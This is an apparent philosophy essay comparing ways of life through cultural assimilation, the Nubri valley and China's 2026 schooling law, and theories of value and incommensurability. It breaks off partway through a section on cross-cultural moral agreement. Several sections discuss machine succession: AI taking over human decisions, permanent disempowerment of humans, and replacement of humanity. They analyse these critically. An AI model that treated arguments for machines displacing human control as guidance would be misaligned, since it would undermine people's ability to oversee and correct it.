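# Judging one way of life better than another: cultural assimilation, conflicting values and machine successors

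## Assimilation, succession and the standards people judge by

Assimilation is a process in which a person or group takes on another society's way of life and loses much of their own. A way of life is a lasting pattern of work, language, family, belief and custom that a group shares. Governments, missionaries, teachers and parents have urged people to assimilate, often arguing that the new way of life would be better. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a similar argument about humanity as a whole. They hold that artificial beings should one day take over humanity's place in the world, or its power to decide what happens there, because what followed would be better.

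Anyone who calls one thing better than another relies on a standard, which is a rule or set of aims for ranking them. In most everyday comparisons, the standard stays the same. A farmer who changes seed wants a bigger harvest both before and after the change. But people who assimilate into a new way of life usually adopt some of its standards too, so they judge the result by partly different standards from the ones they held when they faced the choice. If machines replaced humanity, any later judges would not be human.

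### Forced, chosen and partial assimilation

Psychologists treat assimilation as one possible result of acculturation, the change that follows when groups with different cultures come into continuous first-hand contact. Either group may change, but one usually changes much more. In *Immigration, Acculturation, and Adaptation*, Berry (1997) objected to the assumption that a minority always is, or should be, absorbed into the mainstream. Berry instead sorted people's responses by whether they value keeping their original culture and whether they value taking part in the wider society. The combinations give four strategies, and Berry used different names for some of them when the dominant group leaves people no choice.

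| Strategy | Keep the original culture? | Take part in the wider society? | When the dominant group forces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Yes | Yes | No separate term |
| Assimilation | No | Yes | "Pressure Cooker" (when chosen, "Melting Pot") |
| Separation | Yes | No | Segregation |
| Marginalisation | No | No | Same term, since people rarely choose it |

Marginalisation usually happens when a society presses people to give up their own culture and then excludes them from the new one. Integration requires the smaller group to accept the basic values of the larger society, and the larger society to adapt its schools, health services and workplaces to the people now living in it. Unlike assimilation, integration cannot be done by one person alone, because keeping a language going takes other speakers.

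The line between forced and chosen is less clear than it looks in the table, because bad enough alternatives can push people to assimilate without any official order. Berry noted that in a country whose policies favour assimilation, assimilating may be the easiest course, and a person's own preference may play very little part.

Later research has only partly supported the scheme. According to *The Convergence Between Cultural Psychology and Developmental Science*, a 2020 review, studies that survey people once have found separated and assimilated groups, several distinct kinds of bicultural people, and very few marginalised people. Studies that follow the same people over time have been less likely to find all four groups. The scheme is therefore more reliable for describing what people may want than for counting the types of people there are.

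People also answer Berry's questions differently in different areas of their lives. They may want to keep more of their original culture at home and among relatives than at work or in politics. This is one reason to think in terms of value contexts. A value context is a setting, such as a culture, family, trade or faith, that supplies the standard a person judges by while in it. A nurse who has moved abroad might see bluntness as honest when it comes from a colleague on the ward and disrespectful when it comes from her daughter at dinner, and both judgements would be her own. The idea goes beyond Berry's observation, which concerns how much of a culture people want to keep in each setting, not which standards they apply there.

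### A village decides about a school

Imagine a farming village in a high valley, with its own language. The government offers to build a school that teaches in the national language. The villagers can refuse, but nobody is offering them a school in their own language. They know from neighbouring valleys that the children will learn to read and be able to compete for city jobs, but that most will leave when they finish school and few will come back. In two generations hardly anyone will farm the upper fields or know the rites that go with the farming year. Should the village accept?

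The village is invented, but some real ones closely resemble it. *Geoff Childs and Namgyal Choedup's From a Trickle to a Torrent* (Havnevik, 2020) reviews a study of Nubri, a Buddhist valley in Nepal. About a thousand of its 3,491 people had left, and parents had sent many children to boarding schools and monasteries in Kathmandu and beyond. Those children forget the local dialect, do not learn to farm and herd, know little of the ritual cycle, and feel like strangers in the village. As the harvest shrinks, households struggle to pay the local levies that fund the rituals. The villagers believe these rituals keep the spirits of the land from sending hail and drought.

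The same children become fluent in Tibetan and Nepali, and some learn English as well. They can look for work other than heavy farm labour. Some girls refuse to visit home even in the holidays, because they fear that bride capture, the seizing of a girl for marriage, will force them back into field work and frequent pregnancies. Nubri differs from the invented village in that many of its children go to schools that Tibetan exiles founded, so they move towards a wider Tibetan culture as well as a national one. But Havnevik describes the kind of bargain the invented villagers face, and parents in Nubri accepted it willingly.

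The villagers also have some reason to connect the school with the loss of their language. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, compared 6,511 spoken languages on 51 variables. Languages in countries with more average years of schooling tended to be more endangered. Languages that bordered many others were on average less endangered, which counts against the idea that a small language dies merely because its speakers meet outsiders. The schooling result is a correlation based mostly on national averages, and the best model accounted for 34% of the variation in endangerment, so the study cannot settle what a school would do in one valley.

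Real villages do not always get to decide. In China, a law in force since July 1, 2026 makes the national language the basic language of schooling. In *China*, a report for the broadcaster DW, Dang (2026) wrote that the government says the law will promote national unity and remove disadvantages that ethnic groups face. Dang also quoted Turgunjan Alawdun, president of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile advocacy group, who said that a decade of forced assimilation had already severely damaged Uyghur identity and that the law would deepen the repression. The state news agency Xinhua, in *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026), presented the law as "unity without imposing uniformity" and said that it protects the right to study and use minority languages. In Berry's terms, Xinhua describes integration, while Alawdun describes a pressure cooker. Which description fits depends on whether families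 can in practice keep using their language and whether they can say no. Dang also reported that large protests broke out in Inner Mongolia in 2020 after local authorities banned Mongolian-language textbooks from primary and middle schools.

The invented village is free to refuse the new way of life, so whether that life is better can be judged separately from whether anyone had the right to impose it. Forcing a change on people may be wrong even if the result is good, and people may freely choose a change that turns out badly.

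### Who judges the result

Suppose the villagers judge by their own present values. They care about the rites, the language and having grandchildren nearby, and they also care about food, health and their children's prospects. Within the village, the head of a household, an elderly widow and a girl of fourteen who dreads being carried off for marriage may weigh these things very differently. Present values can also favour leaving. The Nubri parents sent their children away because they themselves prized education and expected it to bring income and status.

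The villagers might instead judge by the values their children will hold as adults. A woman who went through the school and became an accountant in the capital may be glad, at forty, that her parents accepted it. But the school helped form the values she judges by. If the village had refused the school, she might be running a farm at forty and be just as glad that her parents kept her there. If each upbringing produces adults who approve of it, their approval can't show which option is better. The same problem arises if each produces adults who regret it, for example if the accountant mourns a language she can no longer speak and the farmer resents never having gone to the school.

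A third possibility is a standard independent of both. It might include whether children survive infancy or whether a girl can refuse a marriage. Villagers and city people might both accept such a standard, but their acceptance would not be what made it correct. Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard exists, and those who think it does disagree about its content.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) drew the same three-way distinction about whether to use technology to raise human capacities far beyond their present limits. A person could decide by their current desires and values, by the values they expect to have later, or by some set of values that is objectively authoritative for them. Blackford found it plausible that people have no alternative to their current desires and values, but added that current outlooks include some openness to change. This is a version of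 what philosophers call a transformative choice, one that changes the values by which the chooser will later judge it. The village's choice is similar, but most of the later judges will be the villagers' children, so the villagers must also consider what one generation may decide for the next.

### What "succession" can mean

A machine successor is an artificial being or society that takes over humanity's place, its power to decide, or both. Successionism is the view that this should happen, and its open advocates include the writer Daniel Faggella. The word "succession" covers at least three different changes, and an argument for one does not automatically support the others.

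One form of machine succession is a handover of decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The paper rates human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong effective influence). It counts low influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations, under rules its managers can rewrite, has handed over a task but kept the power to decide.

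In a replacement, humans die out and machines carry on as the beings whose lives matter. If a world is good to the extent that its inhabitants' lives go well, then any claim that this world would be better depends on whether machines have lives that can go well or badly. That question matters less in a handover, because people are still alive and their lives can go well.

Humans could also turn into something else gradually. Blackford traces the idea to J. D. Bernal, a scientist who predicted in 1929 that people would extend their tools into living matter and that humanity might split into more than one species. There need not be any moment at which humanity ends, since each generation could differ a little from its parents and regard itself as their ordinary descendants. Some writers think the process is under way. In July 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres published an essay, listed on The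 Nation's *Émile Torres* page, under a title to the effect that the "merge" with AI has already begun.

These changes can occur separately. Humanity could be transformed and still make every important decision itself, or it could hand its decisions over to machines while billions of unaltered people live in comfort. One change can also follow another, as when machines that already make the decisions let the human population dwindle. A person who would trust a machine with the national budget has not agreed to human extinction.

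The three standpoints from the village case also apply to each of these changes. People can judge a machine future by what humans value now, by what those living in that future would value, or by a standard independent of both. Who the later judges are depends on the change. After a handover, they include humans who grew up in a society run by machines. After a transformation, they are our altered descendants. After a replacement, only the machines are left to judge, and their approval would be weak evidence that the change was good, because whoever builds a machine may be able to build it to approve. The village school also shapes its pupils' values, but it starts with children who already have needs and wishes of their own.

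### How far the analogy goes

Assimilation and succession both make "better" hard to assess because they alter or replace the judges. The people deciding cannot consult those who will live with the result, and later approval may be a product of the change rather than an assessment of its merits.

Assimilation most resembles succession by gradual transformation and least resembles succession by replacement. Assimilated people survive the change. The accountant in the capital is the same person who once carried water up the hill, and she can say what she misses. Her children, who never lived in the village, still get hungry, fall ill, fear death and grieve for their parents much as the villagers do, so the two groups have something shared to reason from when they disagree. Machine successors might share some or none of this. No one seriously doubts that the accountant's children have experiences,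 but whether machines would have any is in doubt, and that question comes before any comparison of how well their lives go.

Assimilation is easier to undo than replacement, though only up to a point. A grandchild can learn the old language if speakers or good records remain, and in Nubri a few young women have gone back as teachers and health workers. After a replacement, nobody is left to go back. A handover falls somewhere between the two. It stops resembling a choice that a later generation could revise when it meets the condition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people have no realistic means of restoring their influence.

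An advocate of succession can reply that these are differences of degree. Villagers two centuries ago might have found a modern office worker nearly as alien as people now find an imagined machine, and machines that people build and train on human writing would also inherit something from humans. The strength of this reply depends on what makes a successor's life count as a continuation of ours, and on whether continuation is what matters.

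Berry's scheme also includes integration, which discussions of succession tend to leave out. Here it would mean that humans and machines live in one society while humans keep their own way of life. Berry held that integration requires the dominant group to be open to others living differently. Humans are the dominant group at present and can set the terms, but after a handover, whether integration lasted would depend on the machines.

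## What it means to call one way of life better

An official who tells the villagers that city life is better than theirs could mean several things. The official may mean that it would be better for them or for their children. It may be better as a way of life, just as one knife is better than another as a knife. The official may mean only that city life is better by a particular standard, such as income or years of schooling. Or the claim may be that it would be better outright if people lived as they do in the city, and not just better for particular people or by a particular standard.

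One of these claims can be true while another is false. A move might be better for the girl of fourteen and worse for the widow, or it might raise the family's income and still be worse for both of them. So anyone who wants to dispute the official's remark has to find out which claim the official was making.

### Is anything better outright?

The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that goodness outright was a real property that nobody could define. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he gave an argument meant to work against any proposed definition, such as that the good is what we desire to desire. If "good" meant that, then asking whether it is good to desire to desire a thing would be the same as asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. But anyone can understand the first question, even though hardly anyone has ever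 wondered about the second. Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire might be good, but he thought that because we know what it would be to doubt this, we must have two notions in mind. Likewise, someone who asks whether pleasure is good is not asking whether pleasure is pleasant.

Suppose an official defines a better way of life as one in which people live longer and earn more. A villager can accept every figure about the city and still ask whether life there is better, without misunderstanding the word. The official therefore can't settle the question by definition. Philosophers call this the open question argument.

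The argument shows little more than that. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could sensibly doubt whether water was H2O, even though it was. Long life and income might be exactly what makes a way of life better, but someone would have to argue for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, some theories of ethics still rest on Moore's argument, but some philosophers dismiss it as a crude fallacy.

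Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that philosophers like Moore had misunderstood what sort of word "good" is. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car" in the same way. "Good" works more like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, because what counts as big depends on the kind of thing we are describing. Geach concluded that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so.

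This doesn't make "good" ambiguous or a mere expression of taste. Geach compared it with "the square of". There is no single number you can multiply every number by to get its square, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, because a hygrometer is for measuring humidity, which hygrometers are good is a matter of fact, whether or not you want one.

Nobody designed ways of life for a purpose, as people designed hygrometers, and the term "way of life" may be too general to set a standard for a good one. Geach thought this was true of "event". Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach held that it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good or bad event. Narrower nouns don't help the villagers much, because learning that theirs is a good farming life and the city's is a good commercial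 one would not tell them which is better.

"Human life" covers both the villager's life and the city person's, and Geach's argument offers some hope that a noun of that sort can supply a standard. He admitted that it is much harder to work out what "good" means when applied to "man" or "human act" than when applied to ordinary nouns. But he thought this could be done, and pointed out that everyone has to choose how to act, whatever else they want. If he is right, villagers and city people share a standard because they are all human, but applying it to a machine would take a further argument.

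*Goodness and Advice* (Thomson 1999) kept Geach's conclusion but not his insistence on a noun. Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that a thing can also be good for use in making cheesecake, be good for England, or taste good. She concluded that all goodness is goodness in a way. St Francis and chocolate are both good, but if they shared a single property of goodness, we could ask which of them was better, and she thought that question made no sense.

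Some of Thomson's examples show that "better for" can be factual. Whether hot lemonade would be good for a man with a sore throat depends on his throat and on whether he also has an ulcer, not on anybody's opinion of lemonade. Choosing a career is harder. Thomson allowed that we may be unable to attach weights to the considerations for and against, though there are limits to what counts as a consideration. Choosing between ways of life looks like the same problem on a larger scale.

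We might try to get from "better for" to "better outright" by adding up, so that one outcome is better than another if the gains to those it benefits outweigh the losses to the rest. Thomson thought such a sum could not decide how we ought to act. If someone would profit greatly by making you suffer a small loss, the fact that they would gain more than you would lose does not by itself count in favour of their doing it. A dam that benefits a million city dwellers and floods one valley would test Thomson's view, since many people will think the number who benefit should count for something.

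Stephen Finlay goes further than Geach or Thomson, arguing in a 2014 book that "good" always refers to some end. According to *Confusion of Tongues*, a short review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Finlay holds that a good thing has properties that make it more likely to contribute to whatever ends are salient in the conversation. When a schoolteacher talking about jobs says that the city is better, she means roughly that living there makes a good job more likely. An elder thinking about the harvest rites may deny that the city is better, and both can be right.

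Moore's question arises again here, because the elder can grant that the city serves the teacher's end and still ask whether that end is good. On an account like Finlay's, that is a question about some further end, and repeating it eventually leads to an end that people simply have. This may misdescribe the quarrel, since the teacher and the elder seem to disagree about which ends to pursue, not merely to be talking about different ones. A longer review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Confusion of Tongues*, raised a related doubt about whether Finlay had explained words like "ought" in purely non-normative terms.

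### What a defender of "better outright" needs

Thomson rejected goodness outright, but she explained its appeal well. Whatever you do, the world turns out a little differently than if you had done something else, so how could it be all right to do something if the world will be worse for it?

Probably the strongest defence of "better outright" comes from choices that affect who will exist, which raise what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If the village accepts the school, its young people will meet and marry different partners and have different children. After a few generations, the two possible futures may have almost nobody in common. Suppose that everyone in one future would be healthy and content, and everyone in the other sick and wretched. Most people would say that the first is better. But if nobody lives in both, "better for" cannot rank them, unless existing can be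 better or worse for someone than never having existed, which philosophers dispute. Yet one future still seems plainly better. Someone who calls a future in which machines have replaced humanity better than a human one is also comparing two populations with no members in common, and so probably needs "better outright" more than the official did.

A defender can also answer the example of St Francis and the chocolate by saying that only whole outcomes are good or bad outright, so nobody has to compare the two. Geach's complaint is harder to answer, because "outcome" is about as empty a noun as "event". The defender therefore has to say what makes one outcome better than another. It might be the well-being of those who live in it, or something else, such as how much complexity or intelligence it contains. Moore's argument applies to any such proposal, so the defender can't make it true by definition.

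The defender also has to explain why anyone should care. Moore connected "good" with the thought that a thing ought to exist. A villager who is told that the universe would contain more goodness if she gave up her language may reasonably ask what that has to do with her. None of this shows that there is no such thing as goodness outright, but anyone who relies on it has to explain what it consists in, how we could find out about it, and why it gives people a reason to act.

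### Three lives

In any sense of "better", more than one feature of a way of life matters. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) argued that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. Saying that Mozart is better than Michelangelo is incomplete until we know whether the speaker means at chess, at spelling or in creativity. A covering consideration may be just a list, as when we compare two careers by pay, interest and time left for family.

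Suppose the list for ways of life contains health, kinship and freedom of choice. The villagers score each item from 0 to 10 for their own life, life in the city and life in a neglected resettlement camp. The scores are invented. The last two columns show the totals, first with equal weights and then with kinship counting half as much as each of the other items.

| Life | Health | Kinship | Freedom | Equal weights | Kinship halved |
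|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 15.5 |
| City | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| Camp | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Improved village | 7 | 9 | 6 | 22 | 17.5 |

The village beats the camp under any weights, provided that each item counts for something, because it does better on health and kinship and no worse on freedom. The city also beats the camp, on all three items. These results don't depend on the size of the gaps, so the camp would still come last if you squared every kinship score.

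Whether the village or the city scores higher depends on the weights. The village is 5 points ahead on kinship, 2 behind on health and 3 behind on freedom, so the two tie when the weights are equal. Halving the weight on kinship puts the city ahead by 18 to 15.5, while doubling it instead puts the village ahead by 29 to 24.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a way to reason in such cases without first agreeing on weights. One option ranks above another only if it does so under every weighting that people regard as reasonable. The result, called an intersection ordering, is usually partial, leaving some pairs of options unranked. Here it ranks both the village and the city above the camp, but it doesn't rank the village against the city as long as people regard both halving and doubling the weight on kinship as reasonable.

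The last row of the table counts against reading the tie at 20 as showing that village and city are equally good. Suppose a clinic opens and the elders relax some rules about marriage, so that the village now scores 7, 9 and 6. It is clearly better than the old village. If the old village and the city had been equally good, the improved village would have to be better than the city, just as adding a gram to one of two equal weights tips the scale. But the city is still ahead on health and freedom, and it still wins by 18 to 17.5 if kinship counts for half as much. Someone who accepts both that weighting and the equal one as reasonable can't say that the improved village is better than the city, so they can't say that the old village and the city were equally good.

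### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, though they use the word in several ways. In *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz traced its modern use in ethics to a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that different kinds of liberty may conflict because they rest on absolute values with no common measure. In 1986 Joseph Raz proposed a test by which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. The improved village is such a third option. Raz thought that when two options pass this test, no comparison between them is true.

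The table alone can't show that neither life is better and that the two aren't equal either. The villagers left village and city life unranked because they refused to rank two lives unless every weighting agreed, and a rule like that will leave some lives unranked whatever the lives are really like. There might be one correct weighting that nobody has found. To establish the stronger claim, we would need cases in which people do weigh everything up and still find that neither life is better.

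Chang compared a career in law with a career in philosophy, described so that neither seems better. If the lawyer's salary rises by a thousand dollars, the law career still doesn't seem better. Someone may object that one career is better and we just can't tell which. So Chang also compared a cup of coffee with a cup of tea, where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing.

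Chang argued that such options can be compared, whereas Raz had concluded that they can't. Mozart may be neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. Chang's argument adds an imaginary sculptor, Talentlessi, who is very bad. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If Talentlessi improved in tiny steps, each in one respect only, he could become as good as Michelangelo. No single step seems big enough to make a comparable pair incomparable. If none is, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang called being on a par.

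In the villagers' case, the same argument would start from a city life scored at 6, 4 and 5. That life is plainly worse than village life, because it is equal on health and freedom and lower on kinship. Health and freedom then rise in small steps until both reach 8. Under the rule that a better life must do at least as well on every item, the first step already removes comparability. With health at 6.1, the city is ahead on health but still behind on kinship, so the rule ranks neither life above the other. Chang accepted that small steps can have this effect where such a rule fixes the comparison, and that her argument then fails. It works only where people can balance one item against another. Parents who send a child away to school do seem to balance kinship against prospects, so village and city may well be on a par, but the scores don't prove it.

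Many philosophers think the vagueness of "better" is a simpler explanation. If you take grains from a heap one at a time, no single grain seems to decide whether it is still a heap, yet you end up without one. Elson (2014) argued in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's tiny steps mislead us in the same way, because "comparable with" is itself vague.

John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, used colours to argue that "better" is vague. He compared a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end are definitely not. For some colours in between, the matter is unsettled, and it may well stay unsettled if one of them is made very slightly redder. Nobody thinks this calls for a fourth relation alongside redder, less red and equally red. On Broome's view, each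 of the villagers' weightings would be one way of making "better" precise, and "the city is better than the village" is true on some of them and false on others.

Broome has given up a principle he once used to support this view. It held that if the village is definitely not better than the city, but it isn't definite that the city is not better than the village, then the city is definitely better. Elson gave a counterexample based on his own holiday preferences. He prefers large countries to countries that are not large, and beyond that he doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So for him Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France is neither definitely better than Ireland nor definitely not better. Broome accepted the counterexample, but he still thinks that the principle may hold in ordinary cases and that vagueness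 gives the best account of hard comparisons.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), replied that a decision can settle a vague matter but not a hard comparison. If it is unclear whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, we can simply declare that he does, and nothing remains to find out. If we declare that banking is a better career than interior design, the question of which is better remains. She argued that this isn't just because careers matter so much to us, since the same is true when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings. The reply seems right about what a decision can do. If the village council tossed a coin to choose a weight for kinship, it would not have discovered which life was better. It is less clear that this rules out every kind of vagueness, and Chang granted that most writers on the subject favour some explanation based on vagueness.

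Others deny that there is any gap to explain. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argued that every comparative expression in natural language ranks any two things it applies to. If so, whenever "better" applies to two things, one is at least as good as the other. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) responded to one set of their arguments, which relies on the principle that anything good is better than anything not good.

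### Choosing without exact weights

The dispute has practical consequences. Suppose a family leaves the improved village for the city. Life in the village was not better than life in the city, so the move doesn't seem unreasonable. Years later, the clinic has closed and the old marriage rules have returned, so the village now scores 6, 9 and 5. The family moves back, and this doesn't seem unreasonable either, because life in the city isn't better than life in the weakened village. Yet the family now has less health and freedom than it began with, and no more kinship. Broome discussed a puzzle of this form, and Chang called it normative leakage. A community that assimilates for a generation and then tries to restore a weakened version of its old life could make the same two choices.

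If the trouble is only vagueness, people can avoid the loss by choosing a weighting and sticking to it. Suppose health and freedom each count for 1. Leaving the improved village for the city then makes sense only if kinship counts for 0.6 or less, and returning to the old village makes sense only if it counts for 1 or more, so no single weighting supports both moves. But people may change their minds about kinship between one move and the next, especially after living in a city.

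People who can't agree on one weighting may still agree on a range, and a narrower range lets them rank more ways of life. If the villagers agree that the weight on kinship should be between 0.75 and 1.5, the improved village ranks above the city on every weighting they accept, but the old village and the city remain unranked. Sen made a similar point about comparing one person's welfare with another's. We don't need exact weights to judge whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans.

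Even the verdict against the camp depends on which standards are considered. An ascetic who regards family ties as an obstacle would count a high kinship score against the village, and might prefer the camp. If the camp offered something that the list leaves out, such as safety from floods, it would no longer be worse on every count. Still, it is worse by every standard that the villagers have put forward, and that may be enough for a practical decision.

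Choosing between the village and the city requires knowing how much kinship should count against health, or at least a range. The meaning of "better" doesn't settle this, since a person can understand the word perfectly and have no idea how many points of health a point of kinship is worth.

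## The case for a standard that holds in every culture

Universalism is the view that at least one standard for judging ways of life holds in every culture, whether or not the culture accepts it. The villagers could look to their own customs to weigh kinship against health, but a universalist thinks those customs might be mistaken. A universalist can still admit that nobody has stated the standard correctly yet, that many people would reject it, and that it leaves some ways of life unranked.

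### Judges who know both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is of higher quality. Mill also applied the test to whole "modes of existence", and he let the majority decide if the judges disagreed. On this basis, he held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side of the question.

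Mill's test would disqualify many of the people who argue about assimilation. Neither an official who has never farmed nor an elder who has never left the valley can compare the village with the city. The villagers should ask people who have lived both ways, such as the accountant in the capital or a young woman who came back to teach.

But city life has changed both of these women. The accountant left at seven, so she knew the village only as a child and has never run a household there. A man who moves at thirty-five knows village life much better, but he knows the city as someone who carries bricks and struggles with the language. Nobody lives a complete life in both places, and living in the first affects what a person can enjoy in the second. Those who disliked the city are also more likely to have gone home, so villagers who ask only the returners will get a flattering view of the village.

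Mill saw part of this problem. He knew that people sometimes abandon higher pleasures for lower ones, and he thought that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily when people don't use it. So he relied on judges who had remained equally capable of enjoying both. Suppose the accountant no longer enjoys the harvest rites. She may have learned that they were never worth much, or she may have lost the ability to appreciate them. We need to know which before we can count her preference, but that is nearly the same question we wanted the test to answer.

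Mill did not always rely on judges who had tried both ways of life. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, also from 1861, he thought nobody could doubt that a Breton or a Basque was better off joining the French nation than left to "sulk on his own rocks", but he cited no Bretons who had tried both.

The test works better on parts of a life than on a whole life. A villager who left and came back has opposite loyalties to an emigrant who is happy abroad. If they agree that toothache is worse without a dentist, or that it was terrible to fear being carried off for marriage, their loyalties probably don't explain the agreement.

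### Pleasure, desire and lists

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit divided theories of well-being into three kinds, and many philosophers still use his classification.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They would judge the widow's life and the accountant's in the same way, by how each feels from the inside. Robert Nozick raised the best-known objection in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people think you would miss something by plugging in, such as actually having friends.

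On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The elder may want the rites to continue and the accountant may want a promotion, but the same standard applies to both, so differences in what people want are not evidence against universalism. However, the school will change what the children want, and a desire theorist needs a further rule for whether their earlier or later desires count. People with few options may also learn to want little, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

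Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In a 1980 book, the legal philosopher John Finnis listed life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Such a list stays the same when a child's desires change. Its weakness is that anyone can ask why it contains these items and not others.

These theorists agree more about bad lives than about good ones. Years of untreated pain are unpleasant, almost nobody wants them, and health in some form appears on most lists. A universalist can therefore call the resettlement camp bad for people without choosing a theory. Comparing the village with the city is harder, since a hedonist might favour the village for its company while someone whose list includes knowledge might favour the city. None of the theories applies only to humans, so machines that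 could feel or want things might also have well-being, and some arguments for replacing humanity start from that possibility.

### Shared problems, rival answers

In "Non-Relative Virtues" (1988), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that cultures can disagree about how to live only if they have a good deal in common. She took the idea from Aristotle. Everyone has a body with appetites, faces death, and has to share scarce things with other people. We can use "courage" to mean acting well in the face of danger before anyone has worked out what that involves. A warrior who thinks it involves killing and a pacifist who thinks it involves refusing to kill are therefore giving rival answers to the same question. Nussbaum compared this with thunder. People could use the word for a noise in the clouds long before they knew what caused it, so they could argue about the cause.

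The warrior and the pacifist disagree only if they are answering the same problem. Otherwise they are talking about different things. So disagreement between cultures does not by itself show that no answer is right for everyone. Nussbaum's argument doesn't show that there is a best answer either, just as everybody has to eat but there may be no best cuisine. She accepted that a question can have several good answers and that the right one may depend on local conditions. She also accepted that culture shapes how people experience death or hunger, but thought they still had enough in common to recognise each other's problems.

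The argument applies only to beings that face the same problems. Aristotle thought it absurd to imagine the gods performing brave acts or returning deposits. A machine that doesn't age and can restore itself from a copy may be closer to those gods than to the villagers. It might have no use for courage but still need justice if it has to share electricity.

Nussbaum later used similar ideas to set a standard for governments. She and Sen developed the capabilities approach, in which a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she listed ten that every person should have. They are a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity (which includes safety from assault), the use of one's senses and thought, emotional attachments, planning one's own life, living with others in mutual respect, a relationship with other species and nature,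 play, and control over one's political and material surroundings.

Governments should provide the opportunities without making people use them. Someone who fasts, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well fed. Nussbaum also set a threshold for each item and held that a government can't make up for leaving people below one threshold by giving them more of something else. This reduces the need for the exact weights that the villagers lacked.

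By this standard, a girl who lives in fear of bride capture is below the threshold for bodily integrity, however close her family is. That is a reason to end bride capture, which the village could do without giving up its language or rites. A city where migrants' daughters fear assault on the way to work would fail the same threshold. If everyone in both the village and the city were above every threshold, the list would not rank one place above the other.

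### Was ending slavery an improvement?

Almost everyone now thinks that abolishing slavery made societies better, not just different. But slavery was acceptable by the standards of many slaveholders. The approval of later generations can't settle whether abolition was an improvement, since a society that brought slavery back could teach its children to approve of that too. We seem to need a standard that doesn't depend on what a society accepted before or after abolition. James Rachels gave a well-known version of this argument in "The Challenge of Cultural Relativism" (1986).

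Rachels noticed a gap in this argument. A society can fail to live up to its own ideals. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, charged Americans with betraying the Declaration of Independence and their own religion. A relativist can therefore say that abolition was an improvement by ideals Americans already held. The universalist can then ask about a slave society with no such ideals, whose masters lived up to the ideals they had. Most people would still think that freeing the slaves there made things better. Enslaved people also belonged to these societies, so anyone who says that "the society" accepted slavery has already decided whose opinions count.

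It also matters how people came to change their minds. In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that power biases the moral judgement of those who hold it, and that challenges from the people they dominate can help correct this bias. We have some reason to think people have learned something if they change their view after hearing from those they had ignored, and less reason if they change it after a new government has punished everyone who held the old view. Anderson's approach still needs an account of what counts as a bias, and people in different cultures may disagree about that too.

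If the argument from reform succeeds, universalism is true. But a ban on slavery gives the villagers no help with the school.

### What sixty societies praise

Agreement between cultures might be evidence of a shared standard. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting property.

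They searched an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, a sample meant to represent every region of the world, and collected 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the authors judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the relevant paragraphs, and the three settled their differences by discussion. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was presented as good. The exception was a report from Chuuk, in Micronesia, that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

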